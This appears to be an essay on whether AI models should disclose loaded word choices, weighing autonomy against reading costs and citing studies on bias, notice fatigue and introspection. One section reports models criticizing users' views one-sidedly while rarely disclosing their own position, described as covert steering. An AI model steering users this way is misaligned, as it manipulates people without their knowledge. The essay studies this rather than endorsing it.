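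Anthropic's test compares answers to opposed requests, such as requests for the Democratic and the Republican approach to health care. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether both sides get similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. On even-handedness, the six models tested scored from 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94%.

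Anthropic's test is stricter than a comparison of length, but it doesn't require the two answers to match in wording. Anthropic explains that word choice varies naturally even between balanced responses, so almost no model would pass if, say, an "although" had to appear in the same position in both. But a test that compared only length wouldn't detect one answer using "notably more persuasive language".

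This is sensible for persuasive essays, since an essay for a tougher border should use the vocabulary of people who want one. But a neutral question has no opposite to pair it with, and a model's default vocabulary would show in its answers to such questions. A model could argue both parties' cases equally well and still answer every plain factual question in one party's words.

Another problem with using models to grade vocabulary is that they may share a bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of Anthropic's even-handedness ratings, more than the 85% that Anthropic found among human raters. That's reassuring about depth and evidence, which the graders had to judge. Agreement about labels would be less reassuring, because Rozado found that every chatbot he tested leaned toward Democratic usage. If both graders treated "undocumented" as the ordinary word, they would agree that there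 was nothing to report.

### When a model has an opinion and doesn't disclose it

The closest measurement of how often assistants disclose their influence comes from a study of opinions. Pradhan and colleagues asked six models 220 contested questions that have no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt or whether it's acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI.

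To find out which side a model takes, they described two opposing positions and asked it to pick one, repeating each question six times and varying the order of the positions. They treated the result as the model's own position, though only in the sense of what it picks when it has to choose. In fresh conversations, they asked the model to argue for a given side, to help with a question that someone had put to the user, or to advise the user on a decision of their own. In the last two cases, the user mentioned leaning toward one side and asked for help thinking it through.

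Two other models scored how strongly each response supported either side, on a scale from −4 to +4. With the signs set so that positive numbers favour the model's own side, each question gives two scores: s₁ when the request leans toward that side and s₂ when it leans the other way. From these come two measures:

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A model that supports whatever the user already thinks scores +4 with a user who agrees with it and −4 with one who disagrees, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that argues for its own side with everybody scores +4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. GPT-5.6 Terra's position was that people shouldn't stand up as soon as the plane lands. Its reply scored +3.5 with a user who agreed and +4 with one who disagreed. Its own influence was therefore 3.75 and its ask influence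 was −0.25, so the user's view made almost no difference.

All six models argued the side they were asked to at nearly full strength, whatever their own position (the average ask influence was 3.87). They differed when users wanted help thinking. On public policy, Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly backed whatever the user leaned toward. Grok 4.6 pushed its own view much harder than the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in nearly nine out of ten replies. Pradhan and colleagues point out that Anthropic's paired prompts resemble the arguing task, which every model passed, so a good score on those prompts doesn't predict how a model will advise users.

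They then measured disclosure in two steps, again using two models as classifiers. In one step, the classifiers saw the whole exchange and marked whether the reply criticized or praised only one side. In the other, they saw the question and the reply but not which side the user leaned toward, and marked whether the reply stated a view as the model's own. Hiding the user's leaning matters because a classifier that could see the model opposing the user might let that affect its judgement about disclosure. A label counted only if both classifiers gave it.

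In the version where someone else had asked the user the question, 31% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly. They did so far more often when the user disagreed with the model (46%) than when the two agreed (16%). Of the critical replies, 85% never stated that the model held a view. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Replies that criticized the user's position | Share of those that disclosed a view |
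|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 raises the average considerably. If each model gave about the same number of replies, it accounts for nearly four-fifths of all disclosures, and the other five models together failed to disclose about 95% of the time. Including disclosures that only one classifier detected changes little, with a range from 1% to 44%.

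"Undisclosed" covers quite different replies, though. Grok opened all six of its replies on student debt with "No." A user who favours cancelling the debt can hardly miss the disagreement, but the classifiers counted a view as disclosed only if the model presented it as its own, and Grok wrote as if stating a fact. Grok's replies make up over a fifth of the critical ones. "Covert steering" better describes other replies, such as those about whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several. Claude Sonnet 5, which picked a single repository, offered to "pressure-test" the choice for both users. It told the user who agreed with it that this was a "good starting point", and the user who disagreed that the idea deserved "more scrutiny than it might be getting".

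Some criticism is also what the user asked for, since people who want help thinking something through may want to hear objections. Even users who agreed with the model got one-sided criticism 16% of the time, so the gap between 16% and 46% is better evidence of the model's influence than the 46% alone. Models produced all the scores, with no human ratings to check them against, and each type of request used a single English template.

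Pradhan and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on the three models whose weights are public. The probes were trained to detect whether the model's own position agreed with the one in the prompt. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet on the same policy questions a probe identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When the researchers shifted the activations away from the model's own side, Qwen's average score fell from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, although at full strength the shift garbled about half of its replies. A shift in a random direction had no comparable effect. So these models compute something like agreement or disagreement with the user, and two of them clearly rely on it when they give advice.

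Some of this also applies to word choice. A model can sway a user while sounding balanced, and the repository replies swayed users partly through their phrasing. The differences between models suggest that training affects how often they disclose, so it might affect word-choice disclosure too. The 85% doesn't apply, though, because a model that writes "undocumented" may hold no view about immigration that it could disclose, and nobody has shown that it computes anything like disagreement with "illegal". Disclosing a word choice also requires naming another word, which takes more than adding "I think" to an opinion.

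### Four answers to what users are owed

The case for disclosure starts from the idea that people's judgements are their own only if they can assess what influences them. Readers can look for weak points in an argument for a tougher border, but most won't notice a label, and it contains no argument for them to reject, so it can influence them without their judging it. Hofmann, whom Pradhan and colleagues cite, uses "algorithmic paternalism" for a system that substitutes its judgement for the user's on questions with no right answer, which a default label does to a small degree each time it appears.

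One objection to disclosure is that friends, doctors and journalists constantly choose loaded words, and nobody expects them to add notes. But readers can compare one journalist's words with another's, while an assistant gives the same default to everyone who asks. Pradhan and colleagues worry that assistants will homogenize opinion for this reason. A stronger objection is that disclosure might not restore anyone's judgement, given how little general warnings achieve. This weakens the argument for disclosure but doesn't defeat it, because a patient is entitled to know the risks of an operation even if hearing them won't change the decision, and an assistant's users could have a similar but weaker claim to know that a label is disputed.

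Choosing neutral words without comment protects even users who would skip a note. It adds no length, and it prevents the influence instead of disclosing it afterwards. Where a neutral word exists, as with the nurse, this is better than disclosure. But someone has to decide what counts as neutral. The AP and Pew each gave reasons for their choice and still ended up with different wording. Plain "immigrants" offends almost nobody, but it leaves out legal status, which the sentence was about. If the assistant decides silently, users who would have rejected its choice can't tell that it made one. For "90% survive", the most neutral wording is to say that 90% survive and 10% die, which also serves as a disclosure.

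Others think the assistant should use the user's terms. On this view, a person who writes "illegal immigrants" chose that term, and an assistant that answers with "undocumented" is correcting their language uninvited. That can feel like a rebuke and may distract from the answer. In a letter under the user's name, the assistant should plainly use the user's vocabulary. OpenAI lets its models mirror a user's tone for everyday purposes, as long as the reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral.

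Models may not be able to adopt a user's word without also adopting the stance associated with it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used matched questions to show that a user who writes "illegal" may get a different policy answer along with the familiar word. OpenAI forbids this for objective questions, where the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on the phrasing. Many users also supply no term, or repeat one from a headline without having chosen it. Adopting the user's word is a reasonable default for choosing a label, but it doesn't prevent the shift in stance.

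Explaining word choices only when asked would add the least text. Users who care about labels would get an explanation, and everyone else would get a shorter answer. OpenAI recommends something similar for the side effects of advice: if there are many details, the assistant should summarize the main points and offer a fuller account on request.

But people can't ask about a slant they haven't noticed. Most people who received slanted suggestions from a writing assistant thought the suggestions were balanced. An assistant that waited for questions would inform users who already follow the dispute over labels and miss those the label is most likely to sway. Also, a user who asks "Why did you write 'undocumented'?" wants the model's reason rather than a usage note, and the model may get that reason wrong. Answering truthfully when asked is therefore a minimum that the other three positions can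 accept too, but it's a weak policy on its own.

### Whether a disclosure steers too

Suppose an assistant writes that researchers say "unauthorized immigrants" and other people say "illegal immigrants". The note is true, but it links only the first term to experts. It also leaves out "illegal aliens", which is on Pew's list of four terms. Adding that term could make "illegal immigrants" look like the moderate choice, while naming only "unauthorized" would make the dispute look like a technicality. If selective emphasis counts as steering, as OpenAI holds, then an assistant steers whenever it chooses which alternatives to name.

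The note in OpenAI's own example describes "Black lives matter" as a slogan for civil rights activism, and "all lives matter" as a phrase used by people who rejected the first slogan's premise. So it defines one phrase by what its users support and the other by what they oppose. Someone who meant "all lives matter" literally could easily read the note as an accusation.

The objection is right that no disclosure is neutral, but neither is silence. An assistant that writes "undocumented" without a note favours that term more than a slightly unbalanced note would, because it names no alternatives. A note also shows which terms the assistant chose to mention, so a reader who knows another can object to its absence. The more serious worry is that readers who trust an assistant more because it disclosed one choice of words may be less alert to how the disclosure is worded.

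An assistant's notes can also be slanted as a group, even if each one is fair. If a model adds a note whenever it writes "illegal" but never when it writes "undocumented", users learn that one word is normal and the other needs an excuse. One check is to rewrite the note as if the answer had used the rival label. If the two versions differ in more than the order of the words, one of them is probably slanted. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize, and the same standard could apply to a one-line note about labels.

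The objection matters more when there are more alternatives. "90% of patients survive" has one counterpart, "10% die", so an assistant that adds it has made no selection. When the Finnish pronoun *hän* refers to a surgeon whose sex the text doesn't give, the translator can use only "he" or "she", unless they avoid the pronoun. The list of names for immigrants without legal status is open-ended, so the assistant has to stop somewhere. Giving two or three terms, with the organizations that use them, will usually leave less room for slant than giving a single alternative chosen for contrast.

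## When a disclosure is worth its length

"About 14 million undocumented immigrants lived in the United States in 2023" has 12 words. The disclosure suggested earlier for that sentence, which names two other labels and says the number covers the same people, has 24. A reader would spend twice as long on the label as on the answer. Few people would mind that once, but an assistant makes such choices in almost every reply.

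### What a note costs the reader

Reading time is the easiest drawback of a disclosure to measure. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word note takes 10 seconds to read. At 175, it takes about 14. Older adults and people reading English as a second language tend to read more slowly than average.

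Users don't seem to dislike length in itself. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyzed 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own question. After adjusting for accuracy, as judged by another model, it estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, and that only 9% of users prefer shorter answers. But a 40-word note adds about 50 tokens to answers that average 800, so on these figures it would hardly affect votes. Tentative hedging hurt an answer slightly more, since an answer with it won about 47.5% of the time against an otherwise identical answer without it.

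People can like a long answer without learning more from it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found in an experiment that longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that longer replies from an AI tutor were correlated with lower understanding and more renewed confusion, though a badly confused student may well prompt a longer reply. Concrete elaboration was correlated with better understanding even after controlling for length, which is a mild reason for an assistant to name the other word instead of remarking that terminology varies.

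A note can also make readers miss the answer, or they can miss the note in a long answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a study in which one health chatbot wrote long answers, with its clarifying questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Participants more often scanned these answers for what they needed, though they tended to say they valued the length. Only 1 of 10 participants directly answered a chatbot's clarifying questions, whereas nearly everyone did in a companion study. Ten people are too few to settle much, but the pattern is familiar. A patient looking for a dose will skip a paragraph about terminology, and may miss the dose if it is in that paragraph.

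Users are more likely to skip a note when they have seen many like it. Psychologists call this habituation, and most of the evidence comes from security warnings. In an experiment reported in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded warnings much less by the end, though the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who get used to trivial notifications also start to ignore security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. A user who has skipped ten notes about "undocumented" might then skip the one about a survival rate.

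Users may learn to ignore usage notes more slowly than they do security warnings, because a warning interrupts a task and usually looks the same each time, while a usage note is a sentence with its own content. Nobody seems to have measured this.

The best-known case against notices comes from two American legal scholars, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that the disclosures lawmakers constantly require from businesses and professionals hardly ever work. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) gives two reasons. One is overload, when a single disclosure contains more than people can take in. The other is accumulation, when each disclosure is manageable but there are too many of them. He compares attention to a common pasture on which every lawmaker grazes another animal. His example of accumulation is a mortgage form that a US agency carefully redesigned and that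 scored well in its tests, but that borrowers receive at closing in a stack of at least 50 forms.

One of their critics, Bubb (2015), agrees in *TMI?* that disclosures often fail when they assume that people want to make careful decisions, but he rejects a general presumption against disclosure and asks for tests of which disclosures work. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues more bluntly that the two scholars overreach and ignore many situations where disclosure seems to succeed.

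The overload argument is weak for word choice, since a usage note contains one fact that anybody can understand. The accumulation argument is much stronger. A developer who tests a single note will probably find it clear, quick and harmless, just as the agency found its form, but can't learn much from that test about the fortieth note in a week. Ben-Shahar points out that no single agency has the authority to reduce the number of mortgage forms. An assistant, however, can limit the number of notes in its own conversations because it writes all of them.

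### Doubts that a note creates

A note about a word can make readers doubt the facts around it. The nearest evidence comes from a browser extension that Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built for *Safety Nudges* (2026). The extension has a second model check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude. If the checker finds a problem such as overconfidence or flattery, a small label appears under the reply, and clicking it opens an explanation. The researchers recorded 45 frequent users for a week with the labels hidden and a week with them visible.

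In the second week, participants' average rating of how correct chatbots are fell from 4.07 to 3.87 on a five-point scale. They questioned, checked or corrected 10.8% of the flagged replies, compared with 8.7% when the flags were hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant. So their confidence fell without a clear increase in checking. The flags may not be the whole cause, because there was no comparison group and the two surveys asked about different periods. A fall in confidence is also not necessarily bad, since some of the flagged replies were presumably wrong.

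The harm is easier to identify with labels. The estimate of 14 million is equally reliable whether the people are called "undocumented" or "illegal", so a reader who trusts the number less after reading a note about the label has been misled by the note. The sentence "The number covers the same people under each name" should help prevent this, and it adds nine words, or about two seconds of reading. In the experiment on explanations, "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence considerably, so an assistant that writes "I'm not sure 'undocumented' is the right word" will sound unsure about more than the word.

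A note can also make a plain word look suspect. If an assistant remarks that it wrote "climate change" where others write "global warming", a reader who had never thought of either phrase as political now has a reason to wonder. Participants in the study by Elangovan and colleagues rated about a third of the flags unhelpful. They rated 20% of the flags about overconfidence unhelpful, but 58% of those about "anthropomorphizing", where a chatbot writes as if it had human feelings or experiences. The flags about anthropomorphizing are among the closest to comments on wording.

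Users are just as likely to make the opposite error. When an assistant comments on some loaded words, users may assume that all its other words are neutral. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the week with visible flags.

### A rule for weighing the costs

A simple rule can put most of these costs on one scale. The version below is an illustration with invented inputs, not a published standard. The assistant should disclose a choice of words when

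p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the user, once told, would want another wording or read the text differently, and L is what the user loses in that case if nobody tells them. Users therefore lose p × L on average when the note is left out, compared with a loss of c for every user when it is included.

Decision theorists call this kind of calculation the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants that must either act on a vague request or ask a question first. Their assistant estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, after hearing the answer than it is now, and asks only if that improvement exceeds the loss from asking. If there are two possible wordings, and leaving the wrong one in place causes a loss of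 L, the improvement is p × L. This assumes that the user reads the note and that changing the word causes no loss.

Suppose a manager asks for a dismissal letter and the assistant writes "you failed to meet your targets" where it could have written "you did not meet your targets". Suppose also that one manager in ten would prefer the second version, and that such a manager would spend 30 minutes dealing with an angry reply if they sent the first. Then p × L is 0.1 × 30 minutes, or 3 minutes. A 40-word note takes 10 seconds to read, so the assistant should disclose its choice. The inputs are guesses, but the note would still be worthwhile if only one manager in 170 cared.

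Suppose someone asks for the gist of a film review, and the assistant calls the film "slow" when it could have said "unhurried". If p is 0.01 and L is 20 seconds, p × L is 0.2 seconds, and the same note takes fifty times as long to read as it saves. Over a million such summaries, the notes would take readers about 2,800 hours and save them 56, so the assistant should leave them out.

Repeating a note lowers p, because a user who cares about "undocumented" will probably ask for a different label after the first note, and a user who ignored the first is unlikely to care about the second. If p is 0.1 for the first note and 0.005 for the second, and L is 10 minutes, the value of disclosing drops from 60 seconds to 3. So one note per conversation is usually enough, or one per user if the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

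The second way is habituation. If the chance that a user reads a note fell as steeply as attention did in the security experiment, from 15 seconds to 2, a p of 0.1 would become about 0.013. With L at 10 minutes, the note would then be worth 8 seconds, less than the 10 it takes to read. A skipped note takes only a glance, so c falls too, but c should also include the effect of the skipping habit on later notes. Suppose a trivial note makes the user one percentage point less likely to read the note on the dismissal letter, which was worth 3 minutes. The average loss is 1.8 seconds, nine times what a note on the film summary could have saved.

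### Where the rule fails

The rule counts only what the user loses, but the employee who reads "you failed" may suffer more from it than the manager does. Adding the employee's distress to L doesn't fully fix this, because p still measures whether the manager would want a change, and a manager who likes "failed" will keep it even if the assistant points it out.

Some losses also can't sensibly be measured in minutes. A woman whose biography is translated with masculine endings has lost more than the time it takes to correct them. And if the autonomy argument is right that people have a claim to know when a label is disputed, they have that claim even if they wouldn't act on the information. The rule also doesn't account for small effects on many people. If a label slightly shifts the views of ten million readers, the harm to each is almost nothing, so an assistant following the rule would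 always stay silent, although the total effect on public opinion could be large.

Estimating p is a more practical difficulty. A model that treats "undocumented" as the ordinary word will estimate that hardly any users would want another, and the stronger its slant, the lower its estimate will be. Developers could get better estimates from surveys, or from how often users replace a given word in the assistant's drafts. These would still be averages, and a p of 0.01 can mean that one user in a hundred cares a great deal. An assistant that has information about its user should use that instead of the average.

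### Six cases

Adding "and 10% die" to "90% of patients survive this operation" takes three words and less than a second to read. Without it, a patient could make a decision about surgery that they regret, so the addition is worthwhile at almost any probability of that happening. The same goes for putting "about 30%" next to "unlikely" when describing a side effect. Users may also be more tolerant of disclosures when the stakes are high, since in the study of browser flags they rated 80% of the flags about relying on a chatbot for health or legal matters as helpful.

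**A disputed place name.** Northern Ireland has a city that many Irish nationalists call Derry and many unionists call Londonderry. A traveller who asks for trains to Derry has already picked a name and wants a timetable, so p is close to zero and the assistant should repeat the name without comment. If a charity asks for a leaflet to deliver to every home in the city, p might be 0.3 and the loss would be the cost of a reprint. Both cases involve the same disputed word, so a fixed list of words that always trigger a note would get one of them wrong.

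**A translation that must pick a gender.** *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss in this case by asking 88 people, most of them professional translators, to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Each sentence had to refer to women in one version and to men in another, and nobody corrected both. On average, 250 sentences took 2 hours 27 minutes to correct in the version about women and 1 hour 8 minutes in the version about men. The software mostly assumed men, which added about 19 seconds a sentence to the version about women.

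If the software knows nothing about the person and half the people it describes are women, p is 0.5 and the expected editing time for one sentence is half of 19 seconds, or 9.5 seconds. That is almost exactly the time it takes to read a 40-word note. For a biography of 20 sentences, the expected editing time is more than 3 minutes, and one note covers all of it. These figures probably understate the loss, since the editors could read the target language. A user who can't read Italian won't correct a wrong masculine ending and will send the text as it is.

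**An email that an agent is about to send.** Some assistants work as agents, so they can send an email as well as draft it. Suppose an agent is emailing a tenant's landlord. If it tells the tenant afterwards that "demand" was stronger than "request", the landlord has already read "demand". To be useful, the disclosure must interrupt the tenant before the email is sent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research by Adamczyk and Bailey showing that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing, and research by Mark and colleagues on how long people take to recover from one. The interruption may therefore take minutes of the tenant's time, or delay the email by hours if the tenant is asleep.

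The agent should just send a routine confirmation email, but it should probably ask the tenant about wording before sending a first complaint to a landlord. If it can't reach the tenant, it can reduce L by using the word that is easier to revise. Here that word is "request", because the tenant can still demand the repair next week, whereas it's hard to go from a demand back to a request. The agent can then mention the choice when it reports what it sent.

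Suppose a distressed user writes that their brother "committed suicide". Many mental health organizations prefer "died by suicide", because "committed" suggests a crime. The user might well care about the difference, but a usage note at that moment would read as a correction, which would be hurtful however short the note was. The assistant should write "your brother's death" or use the user's own words, without commenting on terminology. If the user later wants help with a death notice, it would be useful to offer both versions, because other people will read the phrase.

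**Terms fixed by a business customer.** A gym instructs its assistant to call customers "members" and its cancellation charge a "membership adjustment". Users don't need a note about "members". But "membership adjustment" hides that the user will have to pay, so it isn't factually equivalent to "charge". The assistant should state the amount and say that it is a charge, whatever name it uses. Terms such as "pre-owned" for "used" fall in between, because the assistant won't use another word even if asked, and the user might read the offer differently if it did. The business gains from silence while the user bears L, so a business that estimated c itself would have a reason to set it high.

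### Five ways to show the alternatives

A disclosure can be worth making in a five-word clause but not in a 40-word note, because at a reading speed of 240 words a minute, the clause takes just over a second and the note takes ten.

| Form | Extra time for the user | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the sentence | 1 to 2 seconds | everyone who reads the sentence |
| Two versions side by side | the reading time of the second version | everyone |
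| Alternatives on click | almost none unless opened | people who click |
| An answer on request | none unless asked | people who think to ask |
| A question before writing | reading, replying and waiting | everyone |

Readers see a clause such as "unauthorized immigrants, as the researchers call them" along with the word it concerns, before they have formed a view of the answer. This works for one alternative term or one attribution. A sentence that lists three labels and the organizations that use them is hard to follow, so a separate note is better.

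Showing two full versions suits translation, where the list of options is often short and complete. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of "the nurse", which translation systems tend to turn into *enfermera*, the Spanish word for a female nurse. The paper's method produces every grammatically correct gendered version, so that an interface can let the user pick one, without increasing the computation needed to run the translation model.

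However, the list has to be complete and accurate. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT to translate 50 English sentences into Italian in all possible gendered versions, it left out valid alternatives for half of them, and every missing one was feminine. For 17 sentences it added wrong alternatives, in one case translating "mother" as "father", "brother" and "sister". Current models are much stronger, but an incomplete list still looks complete. A user who might wonder about alternatives to a single version will probably assume that two versions are the only ones.

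For longer texts, an assistant could offer several drafts. Fradkin and colleagues estimated the benefit by collecting ten answers to each prompt from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing the answer that best fitted each simulated user's tastes would beat a single answer 61% of the time, compared with 56% for choosing the answer that suited the average user. Their software made these choices, but a person choosing among ten drafts of a 200-word letter would have to read for more than eight minutes. A second draft adds only 50 seconds of reading, which is reasonable for a dismissal letter if the drafts differ in the words that matter and the assistant points out those words.

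Describing the user's tastes to the model beforehand worked even better. On a subset of 100 prompts, a single draft written this way beat the model's ordinary answer 68% of the time, although more than two-fifths of the gain over a fresh ordinary answer came from how users value links. For word choice, this suggests letting users state a preference once, such as "write 'unauthorized'", instead of repeatedly showing them alternatives.

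Stored preferences can have side effects, though. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that had a record of the user liking short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's typical answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it kept fell from 88% to 70%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that share fell from 96% to 89%. Both models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones. A stored preference for one label is safe enough, but a stored preference for "no notes about wording" could also lead an assistant to omit information the user needs, such as "and 10% die".

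Putting alternatives behind a click keeps the page clean. The browser flags worked this way, and 37 of the 45 participants found the flag or conversation they remembered at most slightly disruptive. But the researchers paid a bonus of up to $40 for rating the flags, so ordinary users would probably open fewer of them. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites a study confirming that people rarely read privacy notices hidden behind links. A click is therefore unsuitable for anything the user needs to know, but it suits a long draft with many small choices, where a user who wants to adjust the tone can open the options word by word.

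Explaining word choices only when users ask has the same weakness to a greater degree, because nothing on the page prompts them to ask. One participant in the study of browser flags wrote about going back to chatbots without them, "I sometimes don't think to check."

### Disclosing compared with asking first

Asking a question before writing avoids a wrong draft, but it delays every user, including those who would have been happy with the first version. Suppose reading and answering a question takes 20 seconds, reading a note takes 10, and a revision takes 60. Disclosing then takes 10 + 60p seconds on average, where p is the share of users who want a revision, so it is faster than asking if fewer than one user in six wants one. For most letters and summaries, the assistant should therefore write first and add a note if the word matters.

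An unwanted word takes longer to fix once the user has sent the text. If the landlord has read the email, a one-minute revision is no longer possible, and the user might spend 30 minutes repairing the damage. Asking first then saves time on average if more than one user in 180 would want a different word.

Dong and colleagues tested whether weighing stakes in this way improves an assistant's questions. In one experiment, models played a guessing game with yes-or-no questions, earning 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. When each question lost the model 0.01 points, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best version of a method that kept asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. Across four kinds of task, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set the penalty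 for each question themselves, whereas an assistant that asks a tired manager about "failed" has to guess how much the question will annoy them.

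## Whether a model can report its own alternatives truthfully

Suppose the manager reads a note about the word "failed" and asks what else the assistant might have written and why it picked that word. The assistant could reply that it might have written "did not meet", that it considered this phrase, or that it chose "failed" because the request sounded stern. All three replies are claims about the model, and the manager cannot check them.

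The assistant may not be able to check them either. Once the decoder has drawn "failed", the text doesn't record the probabilities of the other words. When the assistant later comments on its choice, it works from the text and from its activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes the text. The model computed its probabilities from those activations, so they should contain some trace of the alternatives, and a model could in principle use it. But a model that never learned to do so will just write a plausible answer.

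Researchers use the term "privileged access" for information that a model has about itself and that an outside observer with the same transcripts lacks. They disagree about whether language models have any.

### Asking a model which word it prefers

The experiment closest to word-choice disclosure comes from Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They gave models the beginning of a text and two candidates for the next word, then measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct way uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the words:

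direct preference = log P(w₁ | C) − log P(w₂ | C)

Here C is the beginning of the text, and w₁ and w₂ are the two words. With the invented probabilities used earlier, 0.62 for "undocumented" and 0.21 for "unauthorized", the direct preference is about 1.08. The other way is to show the model both words, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is the better continuation. The researchers compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", and averaged over both orders of the words so that a habit of answering "1" would cancel out.

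If models can report their preferences, the two measures should rise and fall together. But that wouldn't show privileged access, because models trained on similar text have similar preferences, so a model could describe its own correctly just by describing what is normal. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore also compared each model's answers with other models' probabilities. Their 21 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, included near-twins that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. A model with privileged access should describe its own probabilities better than its twin's.

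Models' answers fit the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but none of the comparisons showed an extra advantage when a model's answers were compared with its own probabilities. This held for Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, and also among the largest models alone. In a companion experiment on grammar, the models usually picked the correct sentence by either method, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

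These models date from 2024 and were asked which word was better, not which word they would have written. An assistant might rate "unauthorized" as better and still write "undocumented" most of the time.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested newer models on pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Three of the larger Gemma 4 models chose the right sentence far more reliably when asked than when Pasternak compared the probabilities they gave each sentence. Pasternak suggests that models rarely write this kind of emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities less informative but doesn't stop a model from judging a sentence it is shown. The two methods may test separate abilities,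 roughly like speaking and understanding. A current assistant could therefore be excellent at judging words but still give unreliable reports of how often it uses them.

### When a correct report comes from reading the text

Even a correct report may not involve privileged access. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. Temperature is the setting that makes word choice more or less random. Gemini was right with some prompts. They count this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the report.

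Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like showing a patient a thermometer. The patient can then say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it. On their stricter definition, a model introspects only if its method for learning about itself is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, and to report whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a follow-up using only clearly low and clearly high temperatures, the models did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same sentences.

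If the manager asks why the letter sounds harsh, the assistant can reread it and point to "failed". That's useful, though a colleague could do the same. To say truthfully that it nearly wrote "did not meet", the assistant needs information that isn't in the letter.

### Describing the whole range of answers

In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a more ambitious kind of report, a single reply summarizing every answer it might give to a factual question and how likely each was. They separately sampled 50 answers to each question from the model. A perfect summary would be as informative as those samples.

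To measure this, they used a fill-in-the-blank test. They drew another answer from the model, removed a word, and had a second model, the judge, predict the missing word from the summary and then from the 50 samples. The score is the average distance between the two predictions:

score = average of W₁( p(word | summary), p(word | samples) )

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one prediction into the other. In the paper's example, the question is who Australia's first prime minister was, and the blank follows the name "Edmund". With the summary, the judge gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28. With the samples, it gives them 0.78 and 0.18. The summary makes "Barton" sound a little less likely than it is in the model's own answers.

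The researchers scored 20 models in this way. The table gives average scores, in thousandths, for four of them. Lower is better.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
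| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |

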